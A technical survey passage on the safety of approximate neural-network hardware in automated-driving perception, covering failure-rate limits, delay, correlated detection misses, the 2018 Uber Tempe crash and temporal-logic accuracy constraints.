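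The model also treats every frame as a new situation, so one miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses lasting five frames each, although the long miss is far more dangerous. Counting the three misses as three errors instead of 17 would increase the time between failures from 0.4 to about 2.3 hours.

The limit also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. This is doubtful, because heavy spray can both hide a car and make the traffic ahead brake. The assumption can distort the limit by at most a factor of five, since the vehicle could still have one severe miss per million hours even if every such miss happened in a dangerous situation. All of these corrections are far smaller than the factor of 2.4 million.

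### From hours to frames

At ten frames a second, the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour is equivalent to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per frame, or one severe miss in about seven billion frames. By comparison, PointPillars missed about 10% of all objects, and the quantised detectors that Karjol and Hanna tested on driving images missed 58%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the limit, because benchmarks also count distant, half-hidden and parked vehicles that would never affect the planner. Severe misses occurred in 17 of the 25,200 lidar frames, or 0.07%, but that rate is still millions of times too high.

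Better single-frame accuracy cannot close the gap alone, because engineers would have to reduce severe misses by a factor of about two million. They also couldn't confirm the result on a labelled dataset, because human annotators make mistakes far more often than once in seven billion frames. The vehicle can meet the target only if most misses don't affect braking, either because the tracker bridges a short run of missed frames or because another sensor detects the object. The requirement on the network then applies to misses that last too long for the tracker to bridge or that coincide with misses by other sensors.

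### Sharing the requirement among sensors

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW calculated the effect of using several sensors in its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper's example is a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian.

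Suppose the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. A sensor that has never failed in a test may still fail later, so the estimated miss probabilities are slightly higher than the observed ones: 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of this is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

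Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

Nearly all of this improvement depends on the sensors failing independently. If one pedestrian in 10,000 appeared in conditions that blind two sensors at once, the failure probability would rise to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the calculated value. Approximate hardware could link the failures of sensors that otherwise have little in common, for instance if one undervolted accelerator processes both camera and lidar data.

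The framework also replaces the single motorway-wide probability in Oboril and colleagues' model with a separate analysis of each hazardous scenario. For a pedestrian in the lane, engineers would estimate how often this happens, how well each sensor performs and how severe the injuries would be. They would then simulate many random variations and add up the expected harm. This takes far more data, but unlike a single average error rate, it can represent dependence between sensors and the effect of weather or speed. Werling and colleagues warn that they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity rather than realism, so readers can't tell from the paper how many misses BMW's system is allowed.

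### How much delay is acceptable?

A correct detection may still arrive too late. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance as

d = v² / (2a) + v × L

where v is the speed, a the strongest possible deceleration and L the delay between sensing and braking. At 130 km/h and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, braking alone takes about 81 metres, and every 100 milliseconds of delay adds another 3.6.

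Speed can be weighed against missed detections by comparing their effects on stopping distance. At 36 metres per second, an approximation that saves 50 milliseconds shortens the stopping distance by 1.8 metres. If it also makes the network detect the vehicle ahead one frame later, at ten frames a second, the car travels another 3.6 metres before braking. On average, the approximation shortens the stopping distance only if detection is late in fewer than half of all approaches.

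No single maximum delay seems to suit every vehicle. Weng and Yun simulated a car whose network turns camera images directly into driving commands. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the car completed at least 11 of 12 routes, but at 200 milliseconds it completed at most one. In Nascimento and colleagues' intersection test, a delay of 290 milliseconds had no significant effect on collisions, but 580 milliseconds tripled the odds of one. The first car had to steer constantly and received new commands less often as the delay grew, whereas the second only had to choose a gap in the traffic. A manufacturer therefore has to find the limit for its own controller and operational design domain.

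### Streaming accuracy

Standard benchmarks give a network as much time as it needs. *SPARK* (2026) points out that nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving data, doesn't score delay. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced streaming accuracy, a measure that accounts for delay. For each labelled moment in a video, the test compares the latest output the network has finished with the scene at that moment.

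*Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) explains that if a network takes slightly longer than the interval between two frames, its result for frame 1 is compared with the scene in frame 3, and its result for frame 2 is not ready in time. The output's age can reach twice the processing time, because the output stays in use until the network finishes processing the next frame.

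Suppose a stationary car sees a pedestrian half a metre wide crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second. A bounding box that was perfect when the image was taken is off by 15 centimetres after 100 milliseconds. Its overlap with the pedestrian's current box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, is then 54%. After 200 milliseconds, the overlap is 25%. A benchmark that requires 50% would then count a missed detection and a false one, even though the network located the pedestrian correctly in the image it received.

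Li and colleagues tested existing detectors on urban driving videos at 30 frames a second. One of the most accurate had an average precision of 38.0 out of 100 without a time limit, but it took 700 milliseconds per frame and its streaming score was only 6.2. The table compares it with two faster detectors that worked on smaller images.

| Detector | Time per frame | Streaming score | Large objects | Small objects |
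|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Task Cascade, full-size images | 700 ms | 6.2 | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, half-size images | 57 ms | 12.0 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| RetinaNet, one-fifth-size images | 31 ms | 6.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 |

The best detector was neither the most accurate nor the fastest. RetinaNet could keep up with the camera, but at a resolution so low that it found almost no small objects. Speed alone affected the score. In a second run of Mask R-CNN, a slower processor prepared the images, which added 21 milliseconds per frame and lowered the score from 12.0 to 10.6, although the network was the same.

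However, the score is strict. It averages over several overlap requirements, the highest of which is 95%, so even a small shift lowers it. In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) calculated that perfect boxes only 33 milliseconds old would score 73 out of 100 on their driving data. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than half a metre in that time, which rarely determines whether it stops before a pedestrian. Streaming accuracy is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to setting a safety limit.

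### When a faster approximate network wins

An approximate network can outperform its exact baseline if the benefit of its speed outweighs its loss of accuracy. Whether it does depends heavily on the computer. In *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two camera networks, BEVFormer and BEVDet, on a fast and a slow graphics processor. On the fast one, BEVFormer had a streaming mAP of 0.310 and BEVDet had 0.289. On the slow one, BEVFormer processed only one frame every three seconds and its score fell to 0.074, while BEVDet scored 0.254. A benchmark without a time limit would have ranked the networks the same way on both processors.

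There is less direct evidence for quantisation. In *Joint Quantization and Dynamic Partitioning for Context-Aware Edge Vision Transformers* (2026), a 3D detector running partly in 8 bits scored 75% to 76% mAP50, compared with 79.2% when it ran entirely in 16 bits. The delay also fell, but partly because another vehicle did some of the work, so the result doesn't show whether quantisation alone was worthwhile.

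*Chanakya* (2021) notes that adding graphics processors lets a system handle more frames at once but doesn't shorten the wait for any one result. Approximate multipliers and undervolting mainly save energy, so they shorten the wait only if the designer uses the saved power for more computing units or a higher clock speed.

Forecasting makes speed less valuable. When Li and colleagues extrapolated the motion of each detected object to the present, the streaming score rose from 13.0 to 16.7. Switching to a more accurate version of Mask R-CNN then raised the score to 17.8, even though it took 93 milliseconds instead of 57. Sen and colleagues trained a network to predict where objects would be by the time its output was ready. On driving data, this recovered 71% of the accuracy lost to delay and added less than a millisecond of computing. But software can't extrapolate the motion of an object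 that the network never detected. With good forecasting, an approximation that causes more missed detections is therefore harder to justify by its speed.

The best compromise also changes along the route. Weng and Yun's car kept to its lane about equally well with smaller images, but it ran 42 red lights. When it switched to full-size images near traffic lights, it ran 15, with the same maximum delay. The switch relied on perfect knowledge of where the lights were, which a real car would have to take from a map. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) also adapts the settings to the scene instead of choosing those that work best on average. A car with switchable multipliers could try using exact arithmetic near crossings, though the red-light result only concerns image size.

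### Scores that give more weight to dangerous errors

Streaming accuracy still penalises a misplaced box in the next lane as much as one directly ahead. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that depends on the direction of the error. If a truck is 20 metres away, a standard distance measure gives the same error for reports of 18 and 22 metres. But the second is more dangerous, because it makes the planner overestimate the room it has.

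Their score for each detected object is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the share of the real object that the predicted box covers from the car's point of view. The second compares the real distance with the reported distance and drops below 1 only if the box is placed farther away than the object. It would be about 20/22 = 0.91 for the truck reported at 22 metres and 1 for the truck reported at 18 metres. They average this score over all object classes and combine it with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which already accounts for missed and false detections, to get a score they call NDS-USC.

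In an earlier simulation study by the same group, NDS-USC correlated more strongly with the collision rate (0.925) than the standard scores, NDS (0.806) and mAP (0.699). Squaring these correlations shows that differences in NDS-USC accounted for about 86% of the variation in collision rates between detectors, and differences in mAP for about half.

The new study, published in April 2026, compares nine detectors on nuScenes and finds that a detector with higher mAP and NDS does not necessarily have a higher safety-weighted score. Two detectors that did well on the standard scores, PGD and BEVFusion, did worse on dangerous position errors. Engineers choosing between approximations could face the same problem, because two 8-bit versions of a network with equal mAP may differ in how often they place a vehicle farther away than it is.

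Training can also take the direction of errors into account. Liao and colleagues changed the training of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path, to give more weight to the near side of each object. Its collision rate fell by almost 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its NDS dropped slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. A team that selected networks by NDS, the standard score, would have rejected the safer version. But both collision rates come from planned paths on nuScenes recordings, so they can't be converted into failures per hour and compared with the limit for the motorway.

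## Why is average accuracy not enough for a continuous sensor stream?

Average accuracy reflects how many errors a network makes but not when they occur. For a moving car, the timing can matter more than the count. At ten frames per second, ten missed frames in a row leave a pedestrian undetected for a full second, whereas ten missed frames spread over a minute usually do no harm.

Suppose two cars each follow a lorry for an hour, with detectors that process ten frames a second. Each detector misses the lorry in 500 of the 36,000 frames, so both have a miss rate of 1.4%. The first car's misses form 100 gaps of five frames, or half a second each, and its tracker keeps the lorry in memory through all of them. The second car's misses form a single gap of 500 frames. If its tracker drops an object after nine missed frames, the car drives for 49 seconds as if the road ahead were empty.

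### The stopped car ahead

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often a car would hit a stationary vehicle because its detector missed the vehicle. The detector is PointPillars, the lidar network that Oboril and colleagues also tested. The car drives at up to 40 km/h in a small city. The detector processes ten frames a second, and the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed frames.

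The car brakes gently, at 2.01 metres per second squared, to stop four metres behind the obstacle. From 40 km/h, it has to start braking about 35 metres away and needs 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, to stop. If the tracker drops the obstacle during this time, the car stops braking and may even speed up. Once the detector finds the obstacle again, the car has to brake harder to make up for the lost distance.

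Using a physical model and simulations, Salay and colleagues found that the most dangerous interruption begins 19.65 metres before the obstacle, when the car has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second. If the car then accelerates for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, and it needs 15.4 metres to stop under its strongest braking. An interruption longer than 0.48 seconds at that point ends in a crash.

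At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames. The tracker bridges the first nine misses, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses in the 55 frames. This number applies only to the modelled car, whose maximum braking is a weak 2.86 metres per second squared. A car with better brakes could avoid a crash after a longer gap.

If the detector misses the obstacle in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the probability of at least 14 misses is

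P = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. To estimate p, Salay and colleagues ran the detector on frames from KITTI, a collection of driving data from Germany, in which there was a car ahead. They treated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, separately. To be cautious, they put the upper end of a 99% confidence interval into the formula instead of the measured rate.

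| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The two upper bounds differ by about 4 percentage points, but the resulting danger differs by a factor of about 180. A crash requires many misses during the same approach, and a higher miss rate makes each one more likely. By the same formula, an approximation that lowered this detector's recall by 4 points could multiply the danger by a similar factor.

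The detector missed only 3 of the 67 cars in crowded scenes, a smaller share than in ordinary scenes. The upper bound for crowded scenes is higher only because the sample is so small, at 67 frames, so the table doesn't show that these scenes are harder for the detector. If the formula used the measured rates instead of the upper bounds, crowded scenes would be safer, at 1 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter compared with 6 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary scenes.

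Even the cautious bound may be too low. Salay and colleagues calculate the interval with a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial interval for 3 misses in 67 frames has an upper limit of 0.154. At that miss rate, the probability of at least 14 misses rises from 0.2% to 3.6%.

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total, so the combined bound in the paper is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter with a stopped car. Salay and colleagues assume one such encounter every 500 metres, which gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per "state", which is 0.1 seconds of driving. At 36,000 states per hour, the bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one crash in 126 hours. With the exact interval for crowded scenes, the bound would be one crash in eight hours. They present this example as a demonstration of their method and leave the acceptable level to the safety case for the whole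 vehicle.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

The formula assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. If this were realistic, the tracker would almost never lose a car, because at a miss rate of 0.067, nine misses in a row would occur in about one of 840 million encounters. The paper's bound is much higher because it counts any 14 misses, including scattered ones that the tracker would bridge. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too cautious in this respect.

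In another respect it isn't cautious enough, because consecutive frames are almost identical and a detector that misses a car in one frame will often miss the same car in the next. The following table keeps the miss rate at 0.067 and changes only the probability that one miss is followed by another.

| Probability that another miss follows | How often the tracker loses the car |
|---|---|
| 6.7% (independent misses) | 1 in 840 million encounters |
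| 20% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 160 |
| 80% | 1 in 9 |

If a miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another, for example, a run of misses reaches nine frames with probability 1/2⁸, or one in 256. About 1.6 runs begin in each encounter, so the tracker loses the car in roughly one in 160 encounters. This is more than five million times as often as with independent misses, even though a test of single frames would give the same miss rate in both cases.

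In the extreme case, the detector never recognises a particular car. Salay and colleagues write that it is reasonable to assume errors are independent from frame to frame for typical cars, but that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in all later frames too. They also regard errors caused by rain or snow as independent, whereas a surface that reflects the laser poorly causes the same error every time.

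If all misses came from unrecognisable cars, the probability of a crash per encounter would equal the miss rate. At a miss rate of 0.052 and 80 encounters an hour, the vehicle would crash about four times an hour. Even one unrecognisable car in 1,000 would add 0.001 to the crash probability per encounter, ten times the paper's entire bound. The test could not detect this, because the miss rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, and the test's margin of error was 1.5 points even in ordinary scenes.

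*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies the same safety case to a camera detector, YOLOv5x6. It describes the same tracker and the same 9 + 5 misses, but multiplies the single-frame miss rate of 0.232 directly by the frequency of stopped cars, which gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per state, or 18 crashes an hour. This is correct only if the detector misses a car either in every frame or in none. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the tracker would lose a car about once in 177 hours of continuous driving, with the same detector and the same miss rate.

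Quantisation and approximate multipliers repeat their errors, so the misses they add probably come in runs. Misses from undervolting may be more scattered. Direct measurements are scarce. Karjol and Hanna, for example, tested their 8-bit detectors on single images, not on video. The effect is worth measuring on video because, in one 8-bit setting, the warehouse tracker of Anderson and colleagues lost people much sooner even though its overall score was slightly higher.

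### Is a bad batch a bad stretch?

To see whether approximate multipliers cause uneven losses, Spantidi and colleagues split the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images in 100 classes, into 100 equal batches and compared the accuracy on each batch with the exact baseline. ResNet44 lost 1% accuracy on average, but 10 points on one batch. Among the batches that got worse, more than 20% lost over 5 points. ResNet56, tested with a different multiplier, also lost 1% on average, but 16 points on one batch.

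They argue that such drops in accuracy may be unacceptable in an automated vehicle, which processes a stream of sensor data, and that engineers should examine each batch in the stream. They then use temporal logic to limit the drops. However, batches can also differ by chance, so one should check how large those differences would be before treating a bad batch as a warning.

An approximation turns some of a network's right answers wrong and some of its wrong answers right. The paper doesn't report how many answers change in each direction, so suppose that in an average batch of 100 images, 8 go from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by 1 percentage point on average. If the images are in random order, the loss per batch has a standard deviation of about √15 ≈ 3.9 points. The worst of 100 batches typically has a loss about 2.5 standard deviations above the average,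 or 1 + 2.5 × 3.9 ≈ 11 points.

Under the same assumption, about 22% of the batches that got worse would lose more than 5 points. Chance alone could therefore produce both results for ResNet44, so its worst batch isn't evidence that the approximation harms some kinds of images more than others.

The 16-point drop is harder to explain this way. With 15 changed answers per batch, only about one test in 100 would contain a batch that bad. Such a drop would be unremarkable only if about a third of all answers changed between right and wrong. That seems unlikely, because ResNet56 had fewer moderately bad batches than ResNet44: at most 20% of the batches that got worse lost more than 5 points. Something may have made that batch unusually sensitive to the approximation, but this is one batch and the paper doesn't investigate the cause.

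Even a real effect of this kind would not show how the network behaves on a video. Consecutive images in a shuffled test set can be unrelated, but 100 consecutive frames of a video at ten frames a second show ten seconds of the same street. If an approximation makes one parked motorcycle undetectable, the detector may miss it in all 100 frames. A shuffled test set would spread similar motorcycles over many batches, so no single batch would look alarming.

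### Still images and video

A test on still images can also fail to predict how an approximate network performs on video. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about images. The model is meant to run alongside the driving software once or twice a second, classify the scene as "Normal" or "Anomaly", and hand control to a backup system if it finds a hazard.

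On 2,162 still images of damaged and undamaged roads, the 4-bit version of the model found 47.0% of the damaged ones and the 8-bit version found 45.1%. The 4-bit version was also faster, so an engineer would choose it on this evidence. Runwal and colleagues then tested the model on five-second windows of video from clips that British learner drivers use to practise spotting hazards.

| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
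|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards found, out of 66 | 51 | 50 | 7 |
| Recall | 77.3% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| Normal windows recognised, out of 180 | 96 | 99 | 162 |
| Overall accuracy | 59.8% | 60.6% | 68.7% |

The 4-bit version had the highest accuracy but missed nearly nine out of ten hazards. It labeled 90% of the windows "Normal". Because most windows were normal, a program that labeled every window "Normal" would have been 73.2% accurate. The 4-bit version was also only slightly faster, taking 436 milliseconds per window compared with 485 for the 16-bit version.

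The change from still images to video may not have caused the collapse. The still images showed cracks and potholes, while the videos showed traffic hazards. The prompts also differed. The best results on still images came from a long prompt that asked for structured reasoning, while the video prompt limited the answer to three tokens, or word fragments. When Runwal and colleagues shortened the prompt for the still images, the 4-bit version's recall also dropped there, to 5.7%, and the 8-bit version's dropped to 12.5%.

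The comparison between the three versions on video is more reliable because all three received the same windows and instructions. It supports the decision to rule out this 4-bit format for the video monitor. But the model answers questions about whole scenes, so the result doesn't show that a 4-bit object detector would fail the same way.

### Objects missed for many seconds

Long detection gaps already occur without any deliberate approximation. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) followed detection errors over time in two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In one Argoverse recording, BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar data, had no matching detection for a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 frames at ten frames a second. In a nuScenes recording,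 it missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames, or 19 seconds at two labelled frames a second. Independent misses could not plausibly produce such gaps, and a tracker that remembers objects for 0.9 seconds could not bridge them.

BEVFusion may still have detected these vehicles. Kaul and colleagues count a detection as correct only if its centre is within two metres of the vehicle's true centre, so a vehicle whose box is 2.1 metres off counts as missed even though a planner might react to it correctly. The 16-second gap was not an emergency either. The strongest braking it would have required was 2.4 metres per second squared, and both vehicles eventually came to a stop. Across the study, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for critical events.

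Duration also determines the harm from false detections. In one recording, the AB3DMOT system reported a phantom object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Avoiding it never required braking harder than 1.6 metres per second squared, so the error didn't look alarming in any single frame. To include duration, Kaul and colleagues multiply the length of the error by the average braking it would require. By this measure, the phantom would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

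This braking measure can reverse a ranking based on counts. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than another system, CenterPoint (36,239 versus 40,172), but they lasted longer, and their total on the braking measure was about 50% higher. The totals include objects outside the car's lane, because the method checks only whether a collision is physically possible and doesn't use a map. They are therefore suited to comparing systems but not to predicting how often a car would brake.

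Averages can also misrepresent delays. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that recognises roadworks in video. Its advisories were mistimed by 2.7 seconds on average, but the median error was only 1.3 seconds, because a few large errors raised the average. Neither number gives the longest delay, which matters most to a worker in the road.

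### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and discarding its record of her movement. Approximate hardware did not cause the crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected the woman.

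| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
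| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It assumed that an unknown object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle would probably continue along its lane. The woman was walking across the lanes, which the software could have worked out from a few seconds of her positions. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

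At that point, the software suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard, a delay built in to avoid braking for false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limits, so it only sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit the woman at about 63 km/h. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for most of the last six seconds.

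The car had enough room to stop. It was 74 metres away when the software first predicted, 3.9 seconds before the impact, that the object would travel along the next lane. At the software's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 29 metres to stop from its speed at that moment, plus some distance while the braking force built up.

A recall score that ignored the object's class would have counted the woman as detected almost throughout. A score that required the right class would have recorded many errors, but not the fact that each change of class erased her movement history. In this crash, the harm from the sequence of errors also depended on how the rest of the software responded to them.

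The changing classifications were one of several causes. NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. Fortune (2019) quotes NTSB's finding that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes. According to Fortune, Uber told NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

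An approximation could contribute to a similar sequence if two classes had almost equal scores and small arithmetic errors switched which one was higher. The crash report describes no such case, but a team testing an approximate network on video can easily count how often each object's class changes and compare the result with the exact baseline.

### What trackers and other sensors can absorb

One could object to these examples that no well-designed vehicle acts on a single frame. If the tracker and the other sensors remove isolated errors, average accuracy would be a reasonable guide.

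At a miss rate of 0.067, a tracker with a memory of nine frames makes independent misses practically harmless. A longer memory can also handle some grouped misses. If each missed frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another, extending the memory from 9 to 18 frames reduces lost cars from one in 160 encounters to about one in 100,000. But the tracker may then also keep phantom objects for longer, and it has to guess where a real object has moved during the gap. A pedestrian who walks at 1.5 metres per second and turns around during a 1.8-second gap could be more than five metres from the predicted position.

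A longer memory doesn't help with an object the detector has never found, because there is no track to continue. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for missed objects, describes them as silent failures. The detector may appear to work reliably while it misses a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. A planner can be cautious about an object with a low confidence score, but it receives no score for a missed object and so has no sign that anything is missing.

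Other sensors can fill this gap only if they detect the object when the first one fails. Combining sensors doesn't guarantee this. In the BEVFusion example, the network had both camera and lidar data during the 16-second gap. When a single network processes all the data, one error can affect every sensor's contribution.

Liao and colleagues point out that the planner can't reliably avoid obstacles that perception has missed unless it becomes overly cautious. It would have to leave room for a possible pedestrian behind every parked van, even when the detector finds nothing on the road, and the car would move slowly through a city.

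## How can a limit on bad stretches be specified and enforced?

Engineers can write a limit on bad stretches as a formula and use a search program to find approximations that satisfy it. Spantidi and colleagues did this for approximate multipliers, but their formulas constrain accuracy on batches of still images. Other researchers have developed formulas for describing individual road users from frame to frame, which is closer to what driving requires.

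### Signals, formulas and margins

A signal is a number that changes over time, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals. Its simplest statements are comparisons such as "distance > 10 metres", which can be true at one moment and false at another. The operator "always", written □, covers all moments, so □(distance > 10) is true only if the distance stays above 10 metres for the whole drive. With the operator "eventually", written ◇, the comparison has to be true at only one moment. Either operator can have a time limit, so □[0,5] covers only the next five seconds.

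Robustness is the margin by which a formula holds. At a single moment, the robustness of "distance > 10" is the distance minus 10. For "always", it is the smallest margin over time, and for two requirements joined by "and", it is the smaller of their margins. If the smallest distance during the drive is 13 metres, □(distance > 10) has a robustness of 3; if it is 8 metres, the robustness is −2 and the car has violated the requirement. Robustness is more useful to a search program than a yes or no because it shows whether a change has brought the system closer to meeting the requirement.

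Spantidi and colleagues use as their signal the accuracy that a network loses to approximation on each batch of test images. They also use a relaxed "always", which requires a condition to hold for only X% of the batches. The table shows an invented signal of five batches. A negative loss means that the approximate network was more accurate than the exact baseline.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
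| Loss (percentage points) | 1 | −3 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Margin to a limit of 5 points | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 | −2 |

The requirement "the loss is always at most 5 points" has a robustness of 5 − 7 = −2 because batch 5 loses 7 points. If only 80% of the batches have to meet the limit, the worst of the five can be left out, and the smallest remaining margin is 1. A cap of 15 points on every batch holds with a margin of 15 − 7 = 8. The average loss is 1.6 points, so a limit of 2 points on the average holds with a margin of 0.4. The 80% limit, the cap and the average limit together have a robustness of 0.4, the smallest of their margins.

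The 80% in this example can be read in two ways. In the paper's formula, it refers to all batches, but in the accompanying explanation it refers only to the batches that got worse, which here are batches 1, 3 and 5. Only two of these three lost at most 5 points, so the network fails under the second reading.

### Searching for the largest energy saving

The full requirement in the paper has the same three parts: a loss limit for X% of the batches, a cap for every batch and a limit on the average. A search program looks for the largest energy saving at which the network still meets all three.

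The accelerator's multipliers have an exact, a mild and an aggressive mode. For each layer, the program sets what share of multiplications use the aggressive mode and what share use the mild mode, and the rest stay exact. It converts these shares into ranges of weights around the layer's median, where most weights lie. While the network runs, a small control circuit compares each weight with the ranges and selects the matching mode. The extra circuitry increases the area by less than 3%.

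The search has four steps:

1. The program starts with random shares for every layer.
2. It runs the network on the test images and records the loss on each batch and the estimated energy use.
3. It calculates the robustness of the requirement.
4. It changes the shares and returns to step 2, until it has completed a fixed number of runs.

The program chooses the changes with a form of simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse setting so that it doesn't get stuck. It aims for a robustness just above zero, because a large margin means the network could tolerate more approximation and save more energy. At the end, it picks the setting that saves the most energy while meeting the requirement.

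In one example, the program used 50 runs to configure GoogLeNet, an image classifier, for CIFAR-100. The loss had to stay within 5 points for 80% of the batches, within 15 points for every batch and within 1% on average. In run 5, the program put 84% of the weights in aggressive mode and 12% in mild mode, and the network violated all three limits. By run 20, it had cut the aggressive share to 21% and raised the mild share to 49%, which met two of the limits. The setting in run 50 met all three.

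### Comparison with older methods

Spantidi and colleagues tested seven requirements. Six cap the loss on every batch at 15 points and hold 40%, 60% or 80% of the batches to a tighter limit of 3 or 5 points. The seventh limits only the average loss. They combined each requirement with a limit on the average loss of 0.5%, 1% or 2%. They tested seven classifiers on three datasets of tiny images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs) and four classifiers on ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes.

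Two older methods in the comparison, LVRM and ALWANN, control only the average loss. LVRM assigns multiplier modes by weight, and ALWANN chooses a fixed multiplier for each layer. Both always met the average limit. The strictest batch limit allowed a loss of at most 3 points in 80% of the batches, and LVRM met it in only one of the 21 combinations of network and tiny-image dataset, and ALWANN in two. The new method met every requirement for every network and dataset.

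The older methods' failures are unsurprising, since nobody designed them for batch limits. Chance can also cause failures. ResNet44's bad batches can be explained by assuming that 15 of 100 answers change in an average batch. Under that assumption, about 47% of the batches that got worse would lose more than 3 points by chance alone, while the strictest requirement allows only 20%. A network can therefore fail that requirement even if the approximation affects all kinds of images equally.

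To meet this requirement, the search has to find settings that either change fewer answers overall or happen to suit these particular batches. An engineer could limit the number of changed answers directly, without dividing the images into batches.

In the best case, the new method saved more than twice as much energy as the older ones on the same multipliers. The improvement came from a better search, since batch limits can only reduce the maximum saving. LVRM puts whole layers into aggressive mode, which uses up much of the permitted loss. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with an average limit of 0.5%, it used aggressive mode for 76% of the multiplications, exact mode for 22% and mild mode for only 2%. Because energy savings grow more slowly than errors, mild approximation in many layers can save more than aggressive approximation in a few.

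These savings apply to simulated multiply-accumulate units. A whole chip would save a smaller share because its memories keep drawing power, as they do in Fornt and colleagues' undervolted accelerator.

### Pruning and fewer bits

*Automated Energy-Efficient DNN Compression under Fine-Grain Accuracy Constraints* (Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos, 2023) applies the same approach to quantisation and pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. For each layer, the search sets the number of bits for weights and for activations, and the share of weights to remove. The tests used seven ImageNet classifiers, batches of 16 images and an 8-bit baseline.

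The motivating example is a compressed ResNet-18 that lost 2% accuracy on average but more than 30 points on one batch. In a batch of 16, that is a net loss of only five correctly classified images, so such swings are partly due to the small batch size. The requirements are therefore stated in numbers of images. The table shows three versions of them, each with an average loss of at most 1%.

| Version | Extra errors allowed per batch of 16 | Batches that must have no extra errors | Average energy saving |
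|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 5 | 60% | 19.7% |
| Medium | 4 | 70% | 16.8% |
| Strict | 3 | 80% | 11.8% |

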